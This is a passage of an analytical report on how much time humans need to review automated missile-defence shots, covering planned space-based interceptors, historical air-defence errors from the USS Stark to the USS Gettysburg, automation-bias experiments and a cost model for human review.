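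Yet Porter is sceptical of this particular shot. At a March 2025 event, her former boss Michael Griffin said that in most cases a space-based interceptor has no better than "a percent or so" chance of reaching an ICBM in its boost phase. Porter added, "This is physics," according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space Virtual Transcript* (2025). Griffin favours space-based defence against targets it can reach. Lamb's figures are more favourable to the idea, since they give the shot a cost instead of ruling it out. But if Griffin and Porter are right, the strongest example of a decision that must be made too fast for people is a shot that the defence could seldom take.

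A less drastic proposal keeps a person on the loop. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, described fire control in which humans supervise more than they act, according to Defense One (2025). In the boost phase, that supervision is meaningful only if the supervisor can still stop the interceptor after launch.

Michael's argument is about risk, as he told the podcast that the system is "just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". This makes some sense, because most objects above the atmosphere have nobody in them, unlike the aircraft that a ground battery might hit. Lamb and colleagues also estimate that a missed warhead could kill a million people, so wasting an interceptor seems a small loss by comparison.

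His argument has two weaknesses. He assumes that the object is an attacking missile, which is what the 30-second assessment has to establish, and he treats the boost-phase shot as the only one. A single ICBM that gets past the satellites still has half an hour to fly, and the ground-based system can shoot at it in that time, with minutes available for human review. Holding fire in the boost phase gives up one chance to stop the missile. That is a much smaller loss than a city, though still a serious one if the later defences are poor or the attack is too large for them.

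### What a mistaken shot could hit

Rockets that carry satellites look much like missiles in their first minute, and some are converted missiles. The Dnepr satellite launcher uses the first two stages of the Russian SS-18 missile and flies from the same silos. Stein and colleagues based their SS-18 burn time partly on the Dnepr. They warn that a 15-second release time could lead the system to attack peaceful space launches or sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments up briefly and fall back. Lamb likewise expects heavy automation and short decision times to raise the risk of firing by mistake.

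Space launches are common, but no country has ever attacked another with an ICBM. China sends dozens of rockets into orbit every year, and some Chinese and Russian rockets carry astronauts. A defence that ran automatically in peacetime would encounter hundreds of innocent launches before its first real attack, if one ever came, so it would need an extremely low error rate to avoid shooting one down by mistake.

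An adversary could cause such errors deliberately. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching sounding rockets whose boosters give off the same infrared signature as the first stage of a DF-31 missile. Each rocket that fooled the system would use up an interceptor. They expect a system with shorter release times to be easier to fool, because it would be more sensitive and more automatic. A human reviewer might notice the pattern by the third launch, though probably not during the first.

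The shot could also have consequences on the ground. A rocket hit at 150 seconds has not reached orbital speed, so most of its wreckage would fall to Earth. If the target really is a nuclear missile, the collision may stop its engines and leave the warhead intact. The warhead of a North Korean missile aimed at the United States could then come down and explode in China, Russia, Canada or a nearer part of the United States, which Lamb and colleagues call the shortfall problem. They point out that this would happen during a nuclear war and probably over thinly populated land, so it is a poor reason to let the missile through. Still, the moment of impact affects where the warhead may fall, so whoever times the shot is partly choosing that place, and nobody can weigh that choice in 30 seconds.

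A warhead may also explode when the interceptor strikes, either by accident or by design, and the explosion could blind the defence's own sensors while other missiles are climbing. If the warhead survives a badly judged boost-phase shot, debris from the booster may travel alongside it and confuse the midcourse defences.

Russia or China could also misread the shot. Lamb and colleagues note that an interceptor able to hit a missile would also be a potent anti-satellite weapon, possibly able to reach satellites in the highest orbits. A system built against North Korea would also threaten China's nuclear missiles. A Chinese officer who saw an American weapon leave orbit towards a rocket above Asia would have very little time to work out whether the United States was shooting down a North Korean missile, destroying a satellite launcher or starting a wider attack on Chinese forces in space. Any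 American explanation of a mistake would arrive after the officer had reported.

That last risk is harder to measure than the others because it depends on the state of relations at the time. When relations are calm, an American shot at a Chinese satellite launcher would cause a grave diplomatic crisis. During a war over Taiwan, it could look like the start of an attack on China's nuclear forces.

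### What people can decide before the launch

People can make many of the decisions in the weeks before a launch, when they have more than 30 seconds to think. The most important is whether the system may fire automatically at all. In peacetime the United States could require human approval for every shot and accept that approval would often come too late. In a crisis the President could pre-authorise automatic fire for a set period against launches from specified places. Gen. Michael Guetlein, the Space Force officer who runs Golden Dome, wants operators to be able to choose a level of automation "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily.

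A rocket's launch site can help distinguish a missile from a space launch. The silo fields that Stein and colleagues studied are compact. China's field at Hami, for example, has 110 silos within about 25 km of its centre. A rocket launched from there is much more suspicious than one from a known spaceport, and ten launched within three minutes are very unlikely to be carrying satellites. Governments usually announce space launches in advance to keep aircraft and ships away, so the system could hold fire on rockets that match an announcement.

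These rules would work worst against North Korea, the threat that Golden Dome is most likely to face first. North Korea moves its missiles on trucks, might fire only one or two, and also launches satellites. An attacker could also exploit any published rule, for example by announcing its launch if the system ignored announced launches.

The override link that the National Research Council wanted for its interceptors would also help here. If the system fires at 45 seconds and the interceptor flies for up to another 105 seconds, a supervisor could call it off during most of that flight. This would avoid the need for the thousands of extra satellites in the 60-second case. But each false alarm would waste an interceptor, leave a temporary gap in coverage, and involve a visible launch that other countries may misread.

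Sometimes the system could wait for a person to decide. The constellation has to cover the worst case, in which the only available interceptor is at the edge of its reach, about 340 km from the missile if it fires 45 seconds after the missile's launch. An interceptor that will pass within 200 km needs only about 70 seconds to reach the missile, so it could fire as late as 80 seconds after launch, which gives a person 35 seconds to approve or refuse. If one interceptor is in range and is equally likely to be anywhere in the 340 km circle, it will pass within 200 km about a third of the time. A well-designed display would show the operator how long each shot can wait.

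The number of interceptors bought may affect human control more than any of these choices. Lamb and colleagues expect a system like this to take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long to expand substantially. Suppose the United States bought 1,600 interceptors, which is enough against one Hwasong-18 with no decision time. A later President who insisted on 30 seconds of human review would have less than half the 3,600 needed, and the coverage would have gaps. Officials would then face strong pressure to drop the review because of a budget decision that their predecessors may never have discussed as a question about human control.

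### The programme and the dispute in late 2026

The United States has no space-based interceptors in service and may never build them in large numbers. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the plan Guetlein presented in September. The first stage, due by 2028, would link existing defences to protect against an attack on national leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. The second, due by 2035, would rely on newer technology.

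Twelve contractors have passed the first of four milestones for space-based interceptors, which involved testing components on the ground. The next milestone requires them to fly an interceptor to a designated point in space. Those tests begin in 2027, and each team that succeeds will receive $126 million. Reaching a designated point is much easier than hitting an accelerating missile. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's first large tests concentrated on command software and the links between sensors and weapons. Any reduction in decision time would have to come from that software and those links.

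Guetlein said in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* that if boost-phase interception from space is not "affordable and scalable, we will not produce it". According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Space Force gave 18 contractors awards for boost-phase prototypes in November 2025 and later asked industry for proposals for orbital interceptors that would strike in midcourse. A midcourse shot is easier and would give a person minutes to decide, although the interceptor would have to find the warhead among any decoys.

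Funding is uncertain too. The CBO estimates that a system that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, while Guetlein says his programme will cost $185 billion over ten. In September the Senate majority leader indicated that an extra $18 billion was unlikely. Guetlein has warned that the effort would probably end without more money (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*, 2026). In November a former defence official doubted that the programme would survive Trump's presidency (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, 2026).

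After the talks with Anthropic collapsed, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which barred its products from defence work. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a California judge called one such designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, made under a different rule, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it performing authorised national security work. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels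 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably grant it.

The time a person would have to approve a shot depends on the release time the engineers design for, not on any of these rulings. Guetlein has not made that release time public.

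## What has gone wrong when air defences had seconds to decide?

Air defence crews on land and at sea have been making decisions within seconds for decades. Some shot down airliners and friendly jets, and others let a real attack through.

### What the operator can stop

Most of these cases involve one of two American systems, Aegis or Patriot. Aegis links a ship's radars, computers and weapons into one combat system, and the Navy first deployed it in 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service. Patriot is the US Army's mobile battery for shooting down aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles.

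Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four Aegis settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In the manual setting, a person carries out each engagement. In semi-automatic, the computer works out how to hit a target and a person decides whether to fire. The third setting automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile is launched. Only the fourth, Auto-Special, lets the ship fire by itself at anything that meets conditions set in advance, which puts the crew on the loop. A separate switch can block firing in any setting.

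A Patriot crew can pick targets by hand or use semi-automatic mode, in which the computer ranks the threats and the crew presses a button to engage. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless someone stops it. Crews have often used automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft, but this protects a pilot only if the computer has classified the aircraft as an aircraft.

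Stopping a shot also depends on which order the crew receives. In American doctrine, "cease fire" means no new shots, but missiles already in the air continue to their targets. "Hold fire", the emergency order, also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight if they technically can.

Air defences also use Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that sends a coded signal to an aircraft and receives its reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a radio may have failed or someone may have loaded the wrong codes.

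### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. According to the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Adm. Grant Sharp, the crew had plenty of warning. An American radar plane had been reporting the jet's position for about an hour. The jet turned towards the Stark around four minutes before the first missile struck, and fired that missile from about 22 nautical miles away, roughly two minutes before impact.

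The Stark's crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and its jets often flew down the Gulf looking for ships trading with Iran, so the crew expected this one to pass. They radioed it only after it had launched its first missile. The ship's radars apparently never showed the missiles, and a lookout saw the first one seconds before it hit. The ship carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot at incoming missiles without anyone's approval, but the crew had left it on standby.

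The crew started to arm the ship's defences in the last minute, so another 30 seconds at the end might have helped. But they had already let several minutes pass because they had misjudged what the pilot meant to do. Switching the gun to automatic when the jet turned would not have reduced their time to deliberate.

After the attack on the USS Stark, American commanders made it clearer to captains in the Gulf that they could fire without waiting to be hit. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield Iran used for both military and civil flights. The Vincennes shot it down seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people aboard.

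Rear Adm. William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with the ship's computer recordings. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily at about 380 knots and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members remembered it descending and speeding up like an attacking fighter, and had called this out at the time.

The identification error probably arose because an operator pointed his IFF equipment at the aircraft when it was near the runway, then left it aimed at that spot as the Airbus flew on. The equipment seems to have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator reported an F-14 fighter. Another sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. Someone suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but several people told the captain, who was also running the gun battle, that it wasn't. Fogarty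 thought that stress and fixation on the expected attack had led the crew to distort the data without knowing it.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had said he would shoot at 20 nautical miles, but he used some of that time to wait until the aircraft was about 10 away. At 380 knots, the aircraft took over a minute and a half to cover that distance, during which its recorded altitude kept rising while its reported altitude kept falling.

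So the Vincennes already had three times the 30 seconds in question, and the extra time did not correct the mistake. Two altitude readings ten seconds apart would have been enough to show that the aircraft was climbing. But the ship's large displays did not show altitude, so the captain relied on what people called out to him. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, later wrote that he had judged it not to be a threat.

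### Patriot in 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery that should have protected them never fired. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the computer cut it short after 24 bits. That introduced an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

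*3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s*

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. After the radar first detected an object, the software predicted where it would appear next and searched only there. Because the clock was wrong, the software searched the wrong place, found nothing and dropped the track.

The crew therefore had nothing to deliberate about, and 30 more seconds at the same screen would not have helped. The chance to prevent the failure came in the two weeks before the attack. Israel had told the US Army on 11 February that Patriot lost accuracy when it ran for long periods. On 21 February the Army warned users about "very long" running times without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

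In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the opposite error. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew believed it was coming for them.

Britain's Board of Inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the battery had asked the jet to identify itself and received no answer. The battery had not loaded the codes for one IFF mode, and the jet's equipment had probably failed in the other. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not easily check against the wider air picture. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was also too broad. This is dangerous because, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green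 (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a system that follows fixed rules often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the clearest case in which a short delay would have saved lives. But waiting would have been frightening, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the battery at about the time the crew could be sure.

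On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot. After the Tornado, crews had been keeping their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before anything fired. According to Scharre, interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending the crew to prepare. The officer did not know that this would launch a missile. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

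In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed poor friend-or-foe identification, weak links between Patriot and the rest of the air defence, and largely automatic operation by crews trained to trust the software. That design suited an attack by many missiles at once, but in 2003 Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two of its eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. The task force wanted operators to have more control, but they may not use it well, because people who watch a reliable machine tend to stop checking it.

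### Forty-three seconds near Tehran

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation, but did not close its airspace. A few hours later, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran. An Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at it, and all 176 people aboard died.

Iran's aviation investigators gave this account in their final report in 2021. The unit's crew had not properly realigned its equipment with north after a recent move, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving the city therefore looked like something flying towards it. At 06:13:56 the operator reported the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules did not allow him to fire without an answer. He fired anyway 43 seconds after his report, at 06:14:39, and again 30 seconds later.

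The second missile is an unusually direct test of whether another 30 seconds helps. The operator had that long to look again, but his map was still wrong, he still had not heard from his commanders, and he still believed he was shooting at an attacker. More time would have helped only if the message had got through. Misalignment also rotates the map without changing the height shown for an object, so the screen should still have shown the target climbing, which a cruise missile near its target does not normally do.

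Iran's account deserves some caution because Iran was investigating its own forces. Later in 2021, a Canadian government team reported that it had found no evidence that Iran planned the shooting in advance, but it criticised Iran for putting so much of the blame on one operator when senior officials had let civilian aircraft keep flying over an air-defence force on alert.

### Jordan and the Red Sea in 2024

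On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) report in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that the drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, and that the base fired no interceptor. They treat the incident as a failure to tell friend from enemy after detection.

That explanation is uncertain. American officials first said that the troops might have confused the two drones. But The Washington Post reported within days that, according to an early assessment, the enemy drone may have flown too low to be detected, and that the base had no weapon suited to shooting it down. If so, the troops had no decision to hurry or delay. If they did mistake it for their own drone, a schedule and a fixed approach route for returning drones would have helped more than 30 seconds to compare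 two similar dots.

Eleven months later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, an Aegis ship of the same class as the Vincennes, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports no deaths or major injuries. One crew ejected, and the other watched the second missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them.

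The jets had appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group, had been firing. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch was taking over and did not know it had failed again. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots to let a helicopter land, and the radar plane overhead also had a fault, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

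Each of these faults removed one check, and the crew did not know how many they had lost. They also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. An "unknown" contact is much more alarming to someone who believes this and trusts the identification system.

The Gettysburg had little practice with the carrier it was protecting. It had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A joint exercise planned for ten days had lasted two. The ship's crew took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen and did not properly understand when or how the jets would return.

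Investigators blamed the captain most. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and for not speaking up.

The Navy redacted much of the report, and it is unclear how long the captain had. A real cruise missile would have given him about 90 seconds, as with the slower sea-skimmer in the earlier example. Another 30 seconds spent watching the display would probably have changed nothing. A call to the carrier could have changed the outcome, because people there were guiding the jets in to land.

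The second shot was easier to prevent than the first. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) places both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed the markings of friendly aircraft on what others had called a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." A pause after the first launch would have given that message time to reach someone who could act on it. But the battle watch captain, who could have ordered the ship to stop, did not do so for almost five minutes.

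The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. An officer told TWZ that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers.

### The American jets lost over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran. CENTCOM, the American command for the region, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

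The cause is still not public. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reported a general belief that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) covered a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed officials said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. Unauthenticated video of the incident appears to show jets at close range, according to Newdick's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, still lists the three losses as friendly fire and gives no cause.

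If the fighter account is right, this was a pilot's mistake, not a failure of missile defence. It is therefore poor evidence for or against automation in Patriot, although people quickly used it that way. The same goes for the American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM has preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

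### What another 30 seconds would have changed

The table leaves out Kuwait and the F-16. Its last column is a judgement based on the inquiries and press accounts. The Tornado is the only case in which an official board said directly that waiting would probably have worked.

| Case | Error | Deaths | Time for the decision | Would 30 more seconds have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | Miss | 37 | About 4 minutes after the jet turned | Perhaps, at the very end |
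| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Wrongful shot | 290 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Probably not |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Miss | 28 | None, because the computer lost the track | No |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Wrongful shot | 2 | About a minute | Probably |
| Patriot and the Hornet, 2003 | Wrongful shot | 1 | Unclear | Only if someone had noticed the automatic setting |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Wrongful shot | 176 | 43 seconds from report to shot | Only with a working link to commanders |
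| Tower 22, 2024 | Miss | 3 | Unclear | Probably not |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Wrongful shot | 0 | Unclear, perhaps 90 seconds | Only with a call to the carrier |

Extra time helped, or would have helped, when new information was on its way. The Tornado was about to change course, and a radio call was about to reach the Gettysburg. On the Vincennes and near Tehran, people spent the time they had rechecking the same wrong picture. Requiring operators to wait 30 seconds is therefore much less useful than also telling them whom to call or which number to read in that time.

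A person decided to fire at the Airbus, the Tornado, flight 752 and the Gettysburg's jets. Only the Hornet was shot down by a launch that nobody had meant to order. This counts against the idea that human approval is a safeguard in itself, but it doesn't show that a machine would have done better. The Vincennes' computer had the altitude right, but a Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and a fully automatic battery would have fired at it too.

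The wrongful shots in the table killed 469 people and the misses killed 68. Two airliners account for nearly all of the difference, so the totals reflect how many people were aboard the aircraft more than which error is more common. They also leave out the people whom fast shots saved.

There is always an inquiry when a crew hesitates over a real missile and loses the ship, but never when a crew doubts a track, waits, and finds that it is an airliner. The cases that reach the public should therefore also make human review look worse than it is. Even so, none of the three misses here came from a crew that had recognised an attack and was still debating whether to shoot. The Stark comes closest, but her crew did not suspect an attack for most of the time they had.

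No one knows how many good decisions to hold fire have gone unrecorded. The Defense Science Board's task force estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft in 2003, and nearly all of them passed without incident. On the night of the Gettysburg shooting, the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. That decision is on record only because an inquiry was already looking into the other two.

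## Does a person with only seconds to review improve the decision?

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can show how often a hurried reviewer is right, because the researchers know the correct answer each time. The reviewer is in effect one more detector in the chain, with two error rates, the share of wrong shots let through and the share of right shots blocked. Judging a reviewer takes both rates, because someone who refuses every shot lets no wrong ones through but also blocks every right one.

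### Ten seconds in a cockpit

In one of the closest recent tests, *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) put 40 French military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit to fly a 15-minute route at low altitude. Every 90 seconds, a display showed a target and a reference point, with a sentence from a simulated drone describing where one lay relative to the other. While still flying, the crew member had up to 10 seconds to judge whether the sentence was correct. Half of the sentences were wrong.

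On the first day they misjudged about half of them, no better than guessing. They took between 7.5 and 8 seconds on average, so they weren't rushing. Eighteen of them then practised for 45 minutes on an ordinary computer, with feedback after each of 160 attempts on whether they had been right. The next day their error rate was 25%, against 43% for the 22 who had not practised, and they answered about a second faster.

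A reviewer can therefore use most of ten seconds and contribute nothing. In the earlier example, the Sea Sparrow crew had only ten seconds of slack against the fast sea-skimmer. Practice may be an easier way to improve a review than adding time, although nobody in this experiment had longer than ten seconds. Participants also practised exactly the task they were tested on, whereas an air-defence crew cannot rehearse the particular mistake it will meet.

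Both groups also rated the second flight as less demanding, by about the same amount. Feeling used to the job is therefore a poor sign of whether a crew has improved.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may act on bad advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Most of the recent military experiments measure only whether people act on bad advice.

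In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then identified the aircraft, correctly or incorrectly at random, and the cadet could change the answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets changed a correct answer in 8.3% of the trials in which the AI was wrong. A group of 702 members of the public of similar age and education did so in 18.2% of such trials.

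Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In unhurried practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for this gap in skill, but it can't adjust for everything that changed in the three years between the two surveys.

The same paper's figure for how often people rejected correct advice is probably misleading. It reports that both groups did so in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust by far the bigger problem. But the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials would mean that people turned down nearly nine in ten correct answers. The count appears to include everyone whose first answer already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change.

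Each cadet committed to an answer before hearing from the adviser, whereas a Patriot or Aegis operator often sees the computer's label along with the track. Because of this difference, the 8.3% figure is more likely to be too low for air defence than too high.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed the task for an earlier and much larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They gave it to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Learning about AI seems to make people rely on it more at first, and then less as they learn more.

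Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. People who failed every practice round changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Following the advice is sensible for someone who can't identify aircraft, but such a person is a poor reviewer because they will mostly pass on whatever the machine recommends.

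Some military evidence points towards distrust of the machine instead. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, covers two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a system that recommends targets for attack. The team found no automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine. The gap was widest where the strike would do heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

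This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers always defer to computers. It is weaker evidence about how well people review strikes, because it measures whom they believed, not whether they stopped the right strikes. Simulations reported in an article from the Australian Army Research Centre suggest that people may sometimes give the machine's advice no consideration.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on reading pathology images with AI help, found that time pressure made people give the AI's estimate more weight, so their performance suffered more when they followed a wrong one. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent. It is unclear how these results carry over to firing an interceptor, a yes-or-no decision in which the operator cannot partly adopt the machine's answer.

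### Long watches and frequent alarms

All of these people knew they were being tested and would have to make a decision every minute or so. Warning and air-defence crews may wait months for one. Norman Mackworth studied how well people stay alert during long waits for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, after radar operators began missing submarines late in their watches. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps, and had to report the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell noticeably within the first half hour.

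John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army over several decades, applied this to missile defence in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He argued that automation had left crews supervising a machine that nearly always works, a job that people do badly. Their training relied on set drills, which taught them to operate the system but not to recognise when it was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn, who draw partly on his account, attribute the 2003 shootings in part to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

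More reliable software makes fewer mistakes, but the person checking it can be more likely to miss each one that remains. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

When a machine is often wrong, people tend to make the opposite mistake and ignore real alarms. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most volunteers responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If one alarm in ten is real and a crew responds to one in ten at random, it will miss about nine real attacks out of ten. Real crews have other information and don't choose at random, but frequent false alarms still tend to make them miss real attacks. Analysts who watch computer networks for intruders call this alert fatigue, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal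 Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes it as a persistent problem in their work.

When an attack comes, the same crew may have too much to do. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies how people supervise automation, tested this with Stephanie Guerlain in an experiment published in 2007. They had 42 Navy personnel redirect simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, with software to help them replan. The operators performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that people start to fail once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. In a 2004 paper on automation bias, Cummings had already advised against high levels of automation for urgent decisions in changing conditions, because the aid can never be perfectly reliable. The Tomahawk experiment shows the difficulty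 with that advice, since people also become unreliable when they have too much to do.

### How many wrong shots make a review worthwhile

Suppose a reviewer stops 70% of wrong shots and 5% of right ones. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire and 100 are wrong, the reviewer stops 70 wrong shots and 45 right ones. If only 20 are wrong, the reviewer stops 14 wrong shots and 49 right ones. If stopping a right shot is as harmful as firing a wrong one, the review helps overall in the first case and does harm in the second.

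To find the break-even point, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *W* the cost of firing a wrong shot and *R* the cost of blocking a right one. Leaving delay aside for the moment, the review pays if

*0.70 × p × W > 0.05 × (1 − p) × R*

If a wrong shot and a blocked right shot do equal harm, human review reduces expected harm when more than 6.7% of the recommendations are wrong. If a wrong shot does ten times as much harm, perhaps because the target may be an airliner and another defence could still stop a missile, the threshold drops to 0.7%. If blocking a right shot does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 42%.

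A reviewer also stops helping when too many recommendations are wrong. If firing wrongly and holding fire wrongly are equally bad, then once more than 76% of recommendations are wrong, it is better to hold fire every time than to rely on a reviewer who lets 30% of the wrong shots through. The table gives the range in which each reviewer does better than both firing on every recommendation and always holding fire. Hurault and colleagues did not separate wrongful approvals from wrongful refusals, so the rows for their aircrew are based on an even split between the two.

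| Reviewer | Wrong shots stopped | Right shots stopped | Wrong shot costs 10 times as much | Equal costs | Blocked right shot costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70% | 5% | 0.7–24% | 6.7–76% | 42–97% |
| Aircrew after practice | 75% | 25% | 3.2–23% | 25–75% | 77–97% |
| Aircrew before practice | 50% | 50% | Never | Never | Never |
| Veto for obvious errors only | 20% | 0.5% | 0.2–11% | 2.4–55% | 20–93% |

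The reviewer in the last row looks ineffective but is worth having at lower error rates than the reviewer in the first row. The ratio between the two rates sets this lower threshold. Someone who rarely intervenes, and is nearly always right to, weakens the defence very little.

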